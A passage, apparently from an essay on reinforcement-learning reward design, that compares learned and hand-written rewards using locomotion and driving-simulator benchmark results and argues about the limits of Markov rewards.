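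Learned rewards can fail in the same way. Tu and colleagues give an example in which the true reward for one move is 2 but the model estimates 3. The agent then joins parts of two recorded trajectories into a new path and prefers it to the best one. A more accurate estimate would fix this without adding memory. Their method kept the step-by-step reward but changed how the agent learns from it. It averaged 82.9 on nine locomotion tasks, compared with 73.3 for implicit Q-learning with the same kind of reward. This gap is larger than the one between the two reward models that Yuan and colleagues tested on the same tasks with the same algorithm.

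Hand-written rewards can also be hard to get right. Yuan and colleagues wrote a reward with eight factors for a driving simulator. Agents trained on it completed 53% of left turns, compared with 70% for agents trained on a reward learned from workers' comparisons. The hand-written reward did better in plain cruising, with 71% compared with 62%.

The objection is probably right about these benchmarks, but nearly all their tasks come with a Markov reward, so they can't show how often designers want something no Markov reward can express. None of these studies counts failures by cause, and designers can't identify the cause from the failure alone. For example, a designer who tunes the watchman's pay for checking a lock sees only that he keeps checking the wrong number of locks.
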